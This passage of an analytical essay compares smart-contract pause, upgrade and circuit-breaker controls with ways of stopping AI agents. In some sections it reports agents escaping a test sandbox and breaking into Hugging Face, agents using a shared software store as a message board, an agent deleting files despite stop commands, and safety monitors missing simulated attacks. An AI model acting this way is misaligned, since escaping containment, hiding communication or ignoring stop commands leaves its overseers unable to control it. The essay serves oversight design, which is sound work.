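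But Elem and Talmon call overrides crucial for responding to exploits, and they want designers to treat the drawbacks as engineering tradeoffs. Using their work to argue against relying on kill switches for agents requires assuming that the drawbacks are similar for agents, which is only partly true.

The loss of trust is probably the part of the precedent that applies least to AI agents. People choose a blockchain partly because nobody is supposed to be in charge, so an administrator's key takes away something they wanted. A company that runs a payment agent on its own servers can already stop, replace or delete it. Its customers never expected otherwise, so adding a stop button does little to reduce their trust.

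The security problem applies to AI agents much better. Suppose a retailer runs 500 purchasing agents and one account can stop them all. An attacker who steals the account's password can shut down purchasing on the retailer's busiest day. If the same account can also change the agents' instructions, the attacker can redirect payments. The retailer could limit the damage from a stolen password by giving the two powers to different accounts, just as a contract's developers can give its pause and upgrade functions to different keyholders.

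### The case for closer precedents

The third view is that contracts and agents differ in kind, and that people who want to stop agents should look elsewhere for a precedent. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), is the fullest account of what makes agents difficult to stop. It compares agents with escalators, chemical plants and railways, so applying its argument to smart contracts extends it.

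Perez treats a stop as an institution, of which the stopping device is one part. For any technology, Perez asks what somebody can physically stop, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez derives four "paradigms of interruption" from the answers.

The simplest stop mechanism is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. Even so, people don't always press it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

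A chemical plant has to be shut down in a fixed order, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control and simply cutting the power can cause an accident. Trained staff can carry out the shutdown, or an automatic safety system can do it when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. That system runs on software, so attackers can target it. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

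On a railway, stopping one train affects what the trains behind it can safely do, so people elsewhere on the network have to be told about the stop. An 1898 rule book for London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, and had to treat the lack of any further signal as a sign of danger. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who decides where it is safe to stop, rather than applying the brakes.

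Agentic AI is Perez's fourth paradigm and combines the difficulties of the other three. The developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the servers can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. Stopping the agent also does not undo the effects it has already had elsewhere. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, a capable agent may work out how the stop operates and act against it.

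Perez also describes the opposite problem, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. Anyone who builds a stop for an agent therefore has to make sure strangers cannot use it. This case supports the warning drawn from stolen contract keys at least as well as it supports Perez's own argument.

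Smart contracts share features with several of the earlier paradigms. A guardian's pause resembles an escalator button under a locked cover, because it takes a single action that only a few people may perform. Pausing a lending protocol can be more like shutting down a chemical plant, because the pause itself creates losses if borrowers cannot repay while prices are moving. When other contracts depend on the paused one, the effects spread as they do on a railway. People who have run these systems for years presumably know something useful about all three problems.

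Smart-contract pauses also face an intelligent opponent, unlike most emergency stops on escalators and trains. The contract itself does not resist a pause, but a thief can read the emergency code before attacking and try to outbid a pause transaction waiting in the queue. Perez is right that an agent acting against its own stop is new, but a decade of stops that clever people tried to beat is still more informative about this problem than escalator stops are.

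#### Kill functions in algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading looks like a closer match than any of Perez's machines. A trading firm can replace its software at will, but the software sends orders to exchanges the firm does not control, and an order can have costly effects within seconds. An agent that pays suppliers through a bank shares these three features.

The EU already requires a kill switch for such firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it uses, and to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, the kill switch can be a combination of switches and procedures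 rather than a single button, as long as one decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them.

The kill function is only one of several layers in RTS 6, and most of the others act earlier:

- Before deployment, the firm sets limits on an algorithm's orders and positions and on the number of markets it uses.
- Filters block any order with an abnormal price, value or size, and cap the number of messages the firm can send.
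- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system disables itself until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Alerts must reach staff within five seconds of an event, and somebody who does not report to the trader must monitor the trading too.
- The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading, and must test its controls every year at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.

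*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the European Commission's companion rules for trading venues, provides for a backup kill function at the exchange, which can cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to do so. The equivalent for agents would be a bank that can cancel an agent's pending payments when the company's own controls have failed.

The match has limits. An exchange has a definite list of "unexecuted orders", but there is no such list of what an agent has in progress, which might include a scheduled job, an unanswered email and a verbal promise to a carrier. The kill function also cancels only orders that are still waiting. If an agent liquidated a portfolio faster than its owner could read the confirmations, as in one of Perez's scenarios, the completed sales would stand. The venue rules allow an exchange to cancel trades after certain malfunctions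 of its own systems, but not because a customer regrets them.

Trading rules may already apply to some AI agents, beyond serving as a precedent. An agent that places orders for an EU investment firm probably has to comply with RTS 6. ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors on algorithmic trading that also discusses AI, because trading firms now use it widely.

Trading lacks a public record as good as the one for contracts. RTS 6 sets out duties but contains no figures on how often kill functions work in time. In the best-known failure, in 2012, a faulty algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a success for circuit breakers and position limits because the loss was bounded, while a thief can empty a blockchain bridge in a single block. A bounded loss is a low standard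 for success, and 45 minutes is a very long time for a program to run out of control.

#### Market-wide halts

Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers for the whole market. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, trading stops for the rest of the day. The first two halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m., according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors. Trading in an individual share pauses for five minutes if its price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds.

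Exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23 per cent in a day, and have had to adjust them since. In the late 1990s they stopped trading for 30 minutes after the Dow fell 350 points and for an hour after it fell 550. Because these thresholds were fixed in points, smaller percentage falls triggered them as the market rose. By 1998, 350 points was less than 4 per cent of the index. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* reported concern that the halts came too quickly and might cause panic selling, so the exchanges raised the thresholds sharply, to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The present, lower thresholds replaced these in 2013 under a plan that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had announced.

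The new thresholds were not triggered until March 2020, when trading halted twice in four days. These were the first halts since 1997, according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?* So even a mature circuit breaker can offer very few cases to learn from. Anyone setting a spending limit on an agent can still learn from its history that a fixed sum gradually becomes the wrong one. If a company caps its purchasing agent at €50,000 a day and then doubles in size, the cap will eventually block ordinary purchases, and staff will get used to overriding it.

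Blockchain engineers are borrowing from stock markets too. You et al. cite the market halts at 7, 13 and 20 per cent and complain that blockchain bridges have no equivalent graduated defences, although the rate limits on services such as Chainlink's are at least a partial exception. Their own design has a restricted mode, between normal operation and a full halt, that raises transfer fees and limits withdrawals. When they replayed 18 months of data, the design reduced the worst-case shortfall by 73 per cent compared with an ordinary bridge.

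This borrowing helps the case for looking elsewhere, because if contract designers are copying stock exchanges, designers of agent controls might as well study the exchanges directly. However, a market-wide halt has a different purpose from a kill switch. It gives people time to think during a panic, and it stops everyone, including those whose software is working. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a bank that suspends payments by all agents when too many start doing the same thing at once. For a single faulty agent, the trading firm's kill function is a much better comparison.

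### Five questions that divide the views

Someone can hold different views about different controls, and might adopt contract-style spending limits for agents but distrust a master key. The views are easier to compare on specific questions, though some findings will fit more than one of them. If contract guardians usually act too late, that supports the view that the precedent is a warning, but the precedent is still useful if automatic limits kept losses down where people were too slow. Anyone who thinks contracts and agents differ in kind can accept almost any finding about contracts, so the case for that view depends on evidence about agents and the services they use.

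The table lists what each view predicts. The predictions follow from the arguments above, and in most cases no author has stated them in this form.

| Question | Contracts are a useful precedent | Contracts are mainly a warning | Contracts and agents differ in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stop come in time? | People are often late, but automatic limits cap the loss, and will do so for agents too | Most of the money has gone before anyone acts, and faster agents will make this worse | It depends on the service: a trade may complete in an instant, while a bank may hold a payment for hours |
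| Does the power to stop become a weakness? | Multisigs and narrow powers keep the danger smaller than the benefit | Attackers go after the keys, and will go after agents' stop and update controls | Operators already have full power over their agents, so the main danger is a stranger who passes for the operator |
| Can the stop be worked around? | Rarely, if the limit sits in code that the agent cannot change | Often, because attackers find the functions that a pause does not cover | An agent may itself evade the stop, or carry on at another site, which a paused contract cannot do |
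| Can the actions be undone? | More often than now, if designers add escrow and reversible payments in advance | Seldom, because replacing the code does not bring back the money | Some can and some cannot, depending on whether a bank, an exchange or a person received them |
| Who may order a stop, and when may the system restart? | A few named signers for quick, narrow stops, and a wider group for larger changes | Whoever can act fast enough will lack legitimacy, and emergency powers will outlast the emergency | No single party can stop everything, so the law has to divide the duty and set conditions for restarting |

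## Does the stop come in time?

Between April 2018 and April 2022, attacks and accidents cost the users of financial contracts on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain at least $3.24 billion. *SoK* counts 183 victims in those four years, 87 of which had a pause function. Of those 87, 51 used it within 48 hours of the start of the incident, but only one used it within the first hour.

### The record up to 2022

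About half of the 51 teams, or 14 per cent of all the victims, had paused within six hours. The researchers looked for pauses in announcements, social media posts and forum discussions, so they would have missed any that a team didn't make public. But teams have little reason to keep quiet about a fast pause, so the one-hour figure is probably not far wrong.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model of what reduced the harm. A combined measure of how the team reacted, including how soon it paused the contract, was associated with less harm. A combined measure of preparation, which covered audits and whether the contract could be paused at all, had no clear effect (p = 0.21). The sample was small, but the result is plausible because a pause function limits losses only if someone triggers it.

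*SoK* is more encouraging about the time before a theft. In 103 attacks, or 56 per cent, the attacker published the attack contract on the blockchain in one transaction and first used it in a later one, though the theft itself may still have taken only one transaction. Between publication and first use, anyone could read the attack code, and no money had been stolen. This interval averaged about an hour when the only cause was a flaw in a protocol's financial design. Before the attack on a protocol called Formation.Fi, it lasted about 25 days.

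When an attacker publishes the attack contract in one transaction and runs it in another, defenders could in principle work out what the contract does in between. They could then pause the target, or carry out the attack first themselves and return the money. In 2022 the researchers knew of no tool that could do this in real time, and they suspected that this was why attackers still used two transactions when one would do. If so, attackers will probably switch to one once defenders start to use the gap. Attackers can also keep their transactions out of the public queue by sending them to block producers through a private service. At least 18 of the attacks went through such a service, but six of these seem to have been sped up by traders hoping to profit from them, so the attackers in those cases may not have been trying to hide.

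### Faster responses in the later record

Elem and Talmon report much quicker responses. They group the 52 interventions they studied closely according to who triggered the control: a signer set (fixed keyholders), a delegated body (a council with a limited mandate) or a community governance vote.

| Who triggered the control | Cases | Median containment time | Containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
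| Signer set | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Delegated body | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Governance vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The slowest method, voting, has the highest success rate in the last column, but these rates seem to measure the share of money saved or recovered. The 87.8 per cent is the plain average of five percentages, one for each vote. In May 2025, for instance, a thief took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. The community later recovered $162 million, which is roughly the 73 per cent that Elem and Talmon give for the case. So the 38 per cent success rate for signer sets probably means that they saved 38 per cent of the money in an average case, not that they stopped 38 per cent of attacks.

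The five votes also had little to do with stopping thefts in progress. On Sui, the operators who approve blocks had already frozen the $162 million by refusing transactions from two addresses, and the vote only authorised them to move it. Gnosis Chain took about 30 days to recover money by changing the rules of the whole blockchain, and an earlier freeze had kept the money in place there too. A third vote, at the lending protocol MakerDAO, responded to a dollar-linked token losing its peg. Elem and Talmon warn that the figure comes from a small and mixed group, but it is evidence that a community can recover money once somebody faster has frozen it.

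The difference between signer sets and delegated bodies is harder to explain. With nine cases, changing one from a complete failure to a complete success raises the average by 11 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the difference. Protocols that can organise a security council may also be the ones that pay for good monitoring.

The averages overstate how well a typical intervention works. For interventions that stopped a whole protocol or network, mean success was 40.4 per cent but the median was 10.0 per cent. At least half of them saved a tenth of the money or less, and a few very successful ones pulled up the mean. Interventions limited to one account or one function had a median of 25.8 per cent. They were also slightly quicker, taking 90 minutes rather than 114, so narrowing the stop doesn't seem to slow it down.

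### Why the two studies disagree

Suppose a theft starts at noon, the first credible alert comes at 3:00 p.m. and the guardians pause the contract at 3:30. *SoK* measures from the start of the theft and would record three and a half hours. Elem and Talmon measure from the alert and would record 30 minutes. Both figures are correct, but only the longer one measures how long depositors' money was exposed.

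The time it takes to notice an attack can matter far more than the response. Thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022, and nobody noticed for six days. When Chen and colleagues tested automatic checks on past attacks, they found two thefts, from Rari Capital and Yearn, that came before any reported theft in those incidents. They had at first counted both as false alarms.

Even a well-organised response takes longer when measured from the start of the theft instead of from the alert. In October 2024, a $50 million theft from the lending protocol Radiant Capital began at 15:46, and the protocol's council had paused its contracts on every affected blockchain by 17:40. This took nearly two hours, while the median for similar bodies is 60 to 90 minutes from the alert.

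The studies also cover different cases. *SoK* includes the 36 protocols that could pause but did not announce doing so within two days. Elem and Talmon's 52 cases are all interventions that happened, and they probably lean towards successes. They include freezes and network halts as well as pauses.

Part of the gap is probably real improvement, since the newer study runs to 2026 and commercial monitoring services can now trigger a pause automatically. Neither dataset can show how much. A fair comparison would at least need to measure time the same way in both periods.

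### Balancer

The attack on the exchange Balancer on 3 November 2025 comes closest to a controlled experiment. The attacker exploited a rounding error in one type of liquidity pool, a shared fund that traders swap tokens against. Balancer had designed these pools so that they could be paused only for a fixed period after launch and would eventually become immutable. That period had ended for the version 5 pools, so nobody could pause them, but the newer version 6 pools could still be paused.

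Hypernative, a monitoring service, detected the attack. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, the emergency controls had triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every version 6 pool that could still be paused had stopped. Most of the loss was in the version 5 pools. The news site ForkLog reports that the version 6 pools were not heavily drained because they were paused automatically.

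Estimates of the loss vary. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts it at more than $100 million across nine networks. Balancer's own post-mortem, which Elem and Talmon cite, reports $94.8 million stolen and $45.7 million recovered or protected. In *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) report that the attacker drained $128.64 million across six networks in under 30 minutes.

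Keeping the pause on the older pools would probably have saved only part of the money, because the automatic response came 21 minutes after the first alert, and so at least 21 minutes after the attack began. If the money left at a steady rate for 30 minutes, a working pause would have saved less than a third of it. Thieves usually have reason to take the largest sums first, so the real saving might have been smaller. The newer pools may also have survived partly because of the order in which the attacker worked.

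However, the drain may have continued long after the initial theft. Trail of Bits counts three more networks than Barda and colleagues do, and Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported warnings from security firms that money was still leaving. The thief also moved the assets to internal accounts at Balancer before withdrawing them in separate transactions, so a control on withdrawals would have provided another chance to stop the theft.

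Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause should expire only after the code has passed a security milestone, such as a formal proof or a long period of bug bounties without a serious finding. This seems right, because the old pools had run for years and held millions, and a fixed expiry date did not depend on whether the code was safe.

An automatic trigger also has to work in a crisis, when many others are trying to send transactions too. *Defensive Protocol Design*, an article by Dotcom for the security firm Sigma Prime, describes bidding programs that MakerDAO had published for its collateral auctions. They worked well until 12 March 2020, when the network was so congested that none of their bids got through, and other bidders took the collateral without paying the usual price. A pausing program with a fixed transaction fee could fail in the same way.

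### Thefts that take one transaction

No guardian can interrupt a theft that takes a single transaction, as in the attack on Harvest Finance. Many thieves have to work this way because they use flash loans, which let anyone borrow an enormous sum without collateral as long as they repay it within the same transaction. If they don't, the loan and everything they did with it revert. A thief with no money can therefore borrow enough to distort a market. Of the 27 exploits that Chen and colleagues studied, 17 used flash loans.

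A late pause can still protect money that the thief has not yet reached. In May 2025 an attacker emptied one market at Cork Protocol. The team called in outside security specialists and paused the remaining markets within about an hour. The pause came too late for the first market, but it protected the others, which had still been exposed.

A late stop is also better than none because it can keep other people from copying an exploit. A bug made Compound distribute too many of its own tokens, and some users noticed and claimed the excess. The team prepared a fix, but Compound's mandatory delay on changes held it up. According to Dotcom, the team could only watch while other people copied the transaction. The total reached $147 million, although some claimants later returned their tokens.

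People can also lose money after the first theft if they leave an approval in place. Ethereum users commonly approve an application to move a particular token on their behalf, and the approval stays in force until they cancel it. In *Slow Cleanup, Fast Extraction*, Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked such approvals after several incidents. At Unibot, a trading service, users took about 5 hours and 35 minutes after public disclosure to cancel half of the 44 approvals in the sample. One user twice bought back the stolen tokens without cancelling the approval, and lost them again after 60 seconds the first time and 84 seconds the second. Unibot had announced that it was suspending its service, but suspending a service does not cancel its users' approvals.

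A pause works much better against slow-moving problems. When Stream Finance collapsed, Compound was lending against tokens known to have some exposure to it. Compound's risk adviser, Gauntlet, proposed freezing further borrowing of other dollar-linked tokens, and the freeze stopped holders of the doubtful tokens from borrowing sounder ones against them. The danger came from falling prices and developed slowly enough for people to discuss what to do.

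### Checks that run before the money moves

If a theft takes one transaction, the control has to act during or before that transaction. Chen and colleagues, who built a tool called Trace2Inv, ran the largest test of such controls. They collected 2,181 run-time checks from 63 audited projects and their code, then used these and earlier research to define 23 general types of check, or invariants. One type limits how much money can leave in a single call, another limits how much gas a call may use, and a third rejects calls that come through a contract instead of directly from a user's account.

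Trace2Inv sets the thresholds from a contract's history. The researchers applied it to 42 contracts hit by 27 exploits, which caused over $2 billion in losses between February 2020 and August 2022. They set the thresholds using 70 per cent of each contract's earlier transactions. They then counted how many of the remaining transactions each check would have wrongly rejected and tested whether it would have blocked the attack.

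The best single checks each blocked 18 of the 27 exploits. One of them limited the gas available at the start of a call, but in 17 of those 18 cases an attacker who knew about it could have got past it by sending a different amount of gas. The check on who was calling blocked 15 exploits, but knowing about it would not have helped the attacker in any of them. It wrongly rejected 0.2 per cent of ordinary transactions.

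Combining checks worked better:

| Transactions rejected | Exploits blocked, of 27 | Still blocked if the attacker knows the checks | Ordinary transactions wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that come through a contract, use unusually much gas or carry unusually large values | 23 | 20 | 3.99% |
| Any that come through a contract, or that both break a time lock and carry unusually large values | 20 | 18 | 0.28% |

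The stricter combination stops only two additional informed attackers and rejects about fourteen times as many innocent transactions. On a contract with 1,000 ordinary transactions a day, it would reject about 40 of them instead of three. Most developers would presumably choose the milder combination. It added at most 0.68 per cent to gas costs in the contracts the researchers measured, after accounting for a cheaper kind of temporary storage.

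Some other automatic checks did worse on the same exploits. InvCon+, an earlier tool for generating checks, blocked three attacks but would have rejected 73.55 per cent of ordinary transactions if developers had used all the checks it generated. TxSpector, a detector, recognised seven attacks and wrongly flagged 15.3 per cent of ordinary transactions.

The Trace2Inv results are less reassuring today because of problems with the check on who is calling, which both combinations include. Developers usually implemented it by testing whether the immediate caller was also the account that had started the transaction. This test shuts out people who use a contract as their wallet. Dotcom points out that since Ethereum's Pectra upgrade, it no longer proves that the caller is an ordinary user's account. As with self-destruct, a change to the network weakened a control that developers had already put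 into contracts.

Attackers can also get around a limit by dividing a theft into several transactions, each just below it. Dotcom recommends adding a monitoring program outside the blockchain that looks for odd patterns and can pause the contract. The program's criteria can stay secret, whereas anyone can read a limit in the contract's code. The limit still helps, because it forces the thief to use several transactions. The thief can then no longer rely on a flash loan, and the time between transactions gives the program a chance to pause the contract.

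Limits can also contain a loss when nobody reacts. In October 2025 an attacker took $1.8 million from six old contracts of the lender Abracadabra. Dotcom credits the lending caps on those contracts with saving the protocol from ruin. Abracadabra's treasury covered the loss.

A newer design moves the check out of the contract. Some networks built on top of Ethereum have a sequencer, an operator that puts transactions in order before they run. With Phylax's Credible Layer, a protocol's developers write assertions that rule out certain outcomes, such as a healthy loan account becoming open to seizure within a single transaction. The sequencer simulates every transaction first and drops any that would break an assertion. The Linea network added this to its sequencer in January 2026, and the lending protocol Euler is among the early users.

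Elem and Talmon describe the system as having no false positives by construction, which is true only in the sense that it never drops a transaction that obeys the assertions. If a developer writes a bad assertion, the system will drop legitimate users' transactions. Elem and Talmon also give no figures for attacks the system has stopped, so the design is promising but so far unproven. It also depends on the sequencer's operator, who controls whether the assertions apply.

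### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The nearest thing to a containment target for AI agents comes from OpenAI. The company changed its procedures after July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which small detectors check the model's internal activity with every token (roughly, each word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and written reasoning.

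OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. If the activity seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent page. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Together the two steps allow about an hour, which is similar to the time a delegated body takes to respond to an attack on a contract. Knight Capital's faulty algorithm did its damage in less than an hour. But an hour is quick for a break-in that lasts days. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's report of "tens of thousands of automated actions". If there were 20,000 actions spread evenly over two days, about 400 would occur in an hour.

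The best part of the new rule is that an alert of the most serious kind leads to a pause if nobody can explain it, as well as if it is confirmed. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool had alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using a shared software store as a message board. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff still advised that stopping the test was not required, although they had plenty of time to do so. Contract guardians could also pause by default when they are unsure, but their false alarms would lock customers out of their money, while OpenAI's mostly delay its own research.

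OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have left ample time for the 30-minute rule. But OpenAI got this result by replaying an incident it had already studied in detail, and during that study it had improved its monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour involved. Chen and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect, because Trace2Inv set its limits without seeing the attacks. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind at the time of the incident, but did not run them on the tests involved. Balancer's older pools had the same weakness, because the control existed elsewhere but not where the attack happened.

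Response times also cover only the incidents that somebody notices, so a 30-minute rule would never start to run for an attack that the monitoring misses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test of the monitoring that Anthropic, another AI developer, used for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The monitor was run ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten.

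OpenAI's rule covers its own training runs and evaluations with its more capable models, and any use of its Astra models with tools. It does not cover customers' agents in general, so a company whose agent pays invoices has to arrange its own monitoring. That may be expensive, since OpenAI estimates that its system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

OpenAI is also building a system that automatically ends a test if the people it pages do not respond. OpenAI's long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. Smart-contract developers have moved toward automation too, from guardians who wait for a phone call to services that pause a pool automatically.

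### One call or many

Whether a half-hour response helps depends on how an agent does its damage. A break-in takes many steps, because the agent has to find a weakness, obtain credentials and work its way through other people's systems. Sending the wrong message to thousands of customers or making a series of payments to the wrong supplier also takes many steps. Suppose an agent has 500 such payments to make and sends one a minute. Stopping it after an hour would be too late for 60 payments but would prevent the other 440.

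Deleting files can also be like this, because even if every deletion may be final, stopping the agent sooner leaves more files intact. An unsigned incident playbook from AI Investigations mentions an agent that kept deleting files despite repeated stop commands, until its operator killed the process on the machine itself. The source is weak, but the pattern is plausible.

An agent can do other kinds of harm with a single request, such as transferring a company's whole balance, deleting a production database, publishing a secret key or selling a large shareholding. A person who reads the log 30 seconds later can't stop it, just as a guardian can't stop a flash-loan attack. This is true even of a slow agent, because there is nothing to interrupt once it has sent the request.

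The time available to stop an action depends at least as much on the system that carries it out as on the agent, so the number of calls in the agent's log can be misleading. An agent may write a short program that deletes 10,000 records and run it with one call. The operator watching the loop sees a single step, but the database performs 10,000 deletions, and its administrator may still have time to cut the connection. Similarly, if a bank accepts a payment at once but sends it that evening, the company can cancel it until then, even though the agent has finished.

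Experience with smart contracts suggests that when a single call can do the harm, the call should be checked before it goes through. Trace2Inv's method would transfer quite easily to AI agents. A company could record what its payment agent normally does, set limits based on that history and check every new payment against them, either in its own software or at the bank.

False alarms are easier to handle with agents than with smart contracts. A contract can only accept or revert a transaction, so every false alarm turns a user away, whereas a company can hold an agent's payment and ask an employee to review it. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day and the check wrongly stops 0.28 per cent of them, as the milder combination did on Ethereum, the employee has about three extra payments to review. At 3.99 per cent there would be about 40, and the employee might soon start approving them without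 reading them.

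## Does the power to pause and upgrade become a weakness?

*The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) collects 37 security incidents that involved contract upgrades. In 14 of them, somebody used the upgrade power to install malicious code, usually after stealing an administrator's private key. Most of the other 23 seem to have been mistakes by people authorized to make upgrades.

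### What goes wrong in upgrades

Wang and colleagues also searched the first 18 million blocks of Ethereum and the first 32 million of BNB Smart Chain for upgrades. They picked out every contract that had used DELEGATECALL to run code from more than one other contract, then kept those that read the other contract's address from their own storage, because only a stored address can change. They tracked each stored address over time and counted every change as an upgrade. They found 830,387 upgradeable contracts, of which administrators had upgraded 83,085, or about 10 per cent.

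Only 30.0 per cent of the upgraded contracts followed either of the two main proxy standards, which fix the place where a proxy stores the address of its logic. Users generally look up a contract's code on websites called blockchain explorers, which check the standard places first. The explorers failed to recognise 64,273 of the upgraded contracts and displayed the wrong logic for another 319. One developer had put a decoy address in the standard place and the real one elsewhere. According to a comment in the code, the decoy was only meant to make the explorer show the contract's functions, but a thief could use the same trick.

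The 37 incidents fall into four groups, which Wang and colleagues divide into eight types of risk:

| Group | Types of risk | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper initialisation | Nobody properly sets up the logic contract, the proxy, or the variables that an upgrade adds | 4 | Parity, 2017: about $155 million locked forever |
| Collisions | Two pieces of code use the same storage differently; an upgrade removes a function that others call; two functions share an identifier | 7 | Aave, 2023: about $110 million frozen for a week |
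| Flawed business logic | New or changed code contains an error | 12 | SafeMoon, 2023: about $8 million lost after an upgrade let almost anyone create tokens |
| Malicious code injection | Somebody installs code designed to take the assets | 14 | Radiant Capital, 2024 |

Initialisation is a problem specific to upgradeable contracts. An ordinary contract runs its set-up code once, automatically, when the developer deploys it. A proxy needs a separate set-up function, and whoever calls that function usually becomes the owner. In November 2017, somebody took ownership this way of a logic contract that many Parity wallets shared. They then made it self-destruct, which at the time deleted the code the wallets needed to run.

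In the Aave incident, which involved no thief, an upgrade broke the connection to other contracts. The effect was a week-long pause that nobody had ordered.

Mistakes also caused larger losses than malicious upgrades in this collection. The 14 malicious upgrades led to losses of about $115 million, while two initialisation failures at Parity in 2017 led to losses of $189 million. Some attackers didn't need stolen keys. In two cases they got their code approved by a vote, and in another the developers had left the upgrade function open to everyone.

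Wang and colleagues also report 31,407 "issues" in the wider set of contracts, but not all of these are holes a thief could use. The total includes 19,619 contracts with nothing in the standard slot for an administrator's address, often because the developers gave the administrator's role to the contract's owner. Another 7,061 are upgrades that added code for moving assets or changing privileges, which can have legitimate uses.

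### Why developers upgrade, and whether it helps

Developers mostly use the upgrade power for things other than repairing dangerous bugs, though that is how they defend it. In *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) traced the history of 32,186 Ethereum proxies and found that only 583 (1.8 per cent) had ever changed their logic. Wang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 10 per cent, probably because Liu and colleagues looked only at proxies with published source code and a standard function for finding the logic. On either estimate, most proxies have never been upgraded, but a thief can steal their upgrade keys as easily as keys that have been used.

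Three of the researchers read the code changes and labelled each upgrade with one or more purposes. Usability improvements, mainly new or changed features, appeared in 93 per cent of upgrades, security improvements in 26 per cent and bug fixes in 25 per cent. Most upgrades therefore exposed new code to attackers without including a security improvement.

An upgrade, even one meant to fix a bug, can also introduce a new vulnerability. On 26 April 2024 a thief took about $300,000 from Pike Finance, a lending protocol. The team upgraded the contract to fix the bug, but the new version arranged its storage differently, and the contract behaved as if nobody had initialised it. Another attacker made himself administrator, installed his own logic and took $1.6 million. In 2022 the Nomad bridge lost $190 million after an upgrade in which somebody called the set-up function with the wrong value, which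 made the bridge accept every message as valid. *SoK: Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss* (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025) attributes 24 per cent of 50 severe attacks to failures of this general kind, in how teams maintain and govern a protocol. The sample excludes thefts that needed only a stolen key.

The bleakest statistic comes from Qasse (2024), in *Immutable Yet Mutable*, a doctoral thesis. According to its summary, 38 per cent of upgrades "effectively mitigated vulnerabilities", while 62 per cent left existing ones in place or introduced new ones. The sample was 1,242 proxies with 2,746 versions of their logic, and the detailed results look rather different:

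| Result of the upgrade | Share of versions | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed a flaw | 20.47% | Positive |
| Had nothing to fix and introduced nothing | 17.83% | Positive |
| Left existing flaws unfixed | 38.36% | Negative |
| Introduced a flaw | 23.35% | Negative |

About a fifth of upgrades fixed something, and slightly more made something worse. The largest group missed an opportunity to fix old flaws, but those upgrades did not create the danger.

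"Flaw" is also a broad term here. Qasse ran 13 automatic tools and kept only the warnings on which most of the relevant tools agreed, which cut 271,485 warnings to 7,153. The most common kind was wasteful use of gas. Others included an outdated compiler and functions whose visibility the developer had not stated, which Qasse acknowledges may sometimes be deliberate. Chaliasos and colleagues found that such tools miss most of the flaws that thieves exploit. The thesis is therefore decent evidence that upgrades seldom tidy up code, but weak evidence about whether they make theft more likely.

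Checking each upgrade against the previous version should help. *USCSA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that looks for flaws in the changed lines. In a hand-checked sample of 500 contracts, about 92 per cent of the tool's warnings were correct, and it found about 90 per cent of the flaws. It relies partly on Slither, so it probably misses some of the same flaws that Slither does.

### Radiant Capital

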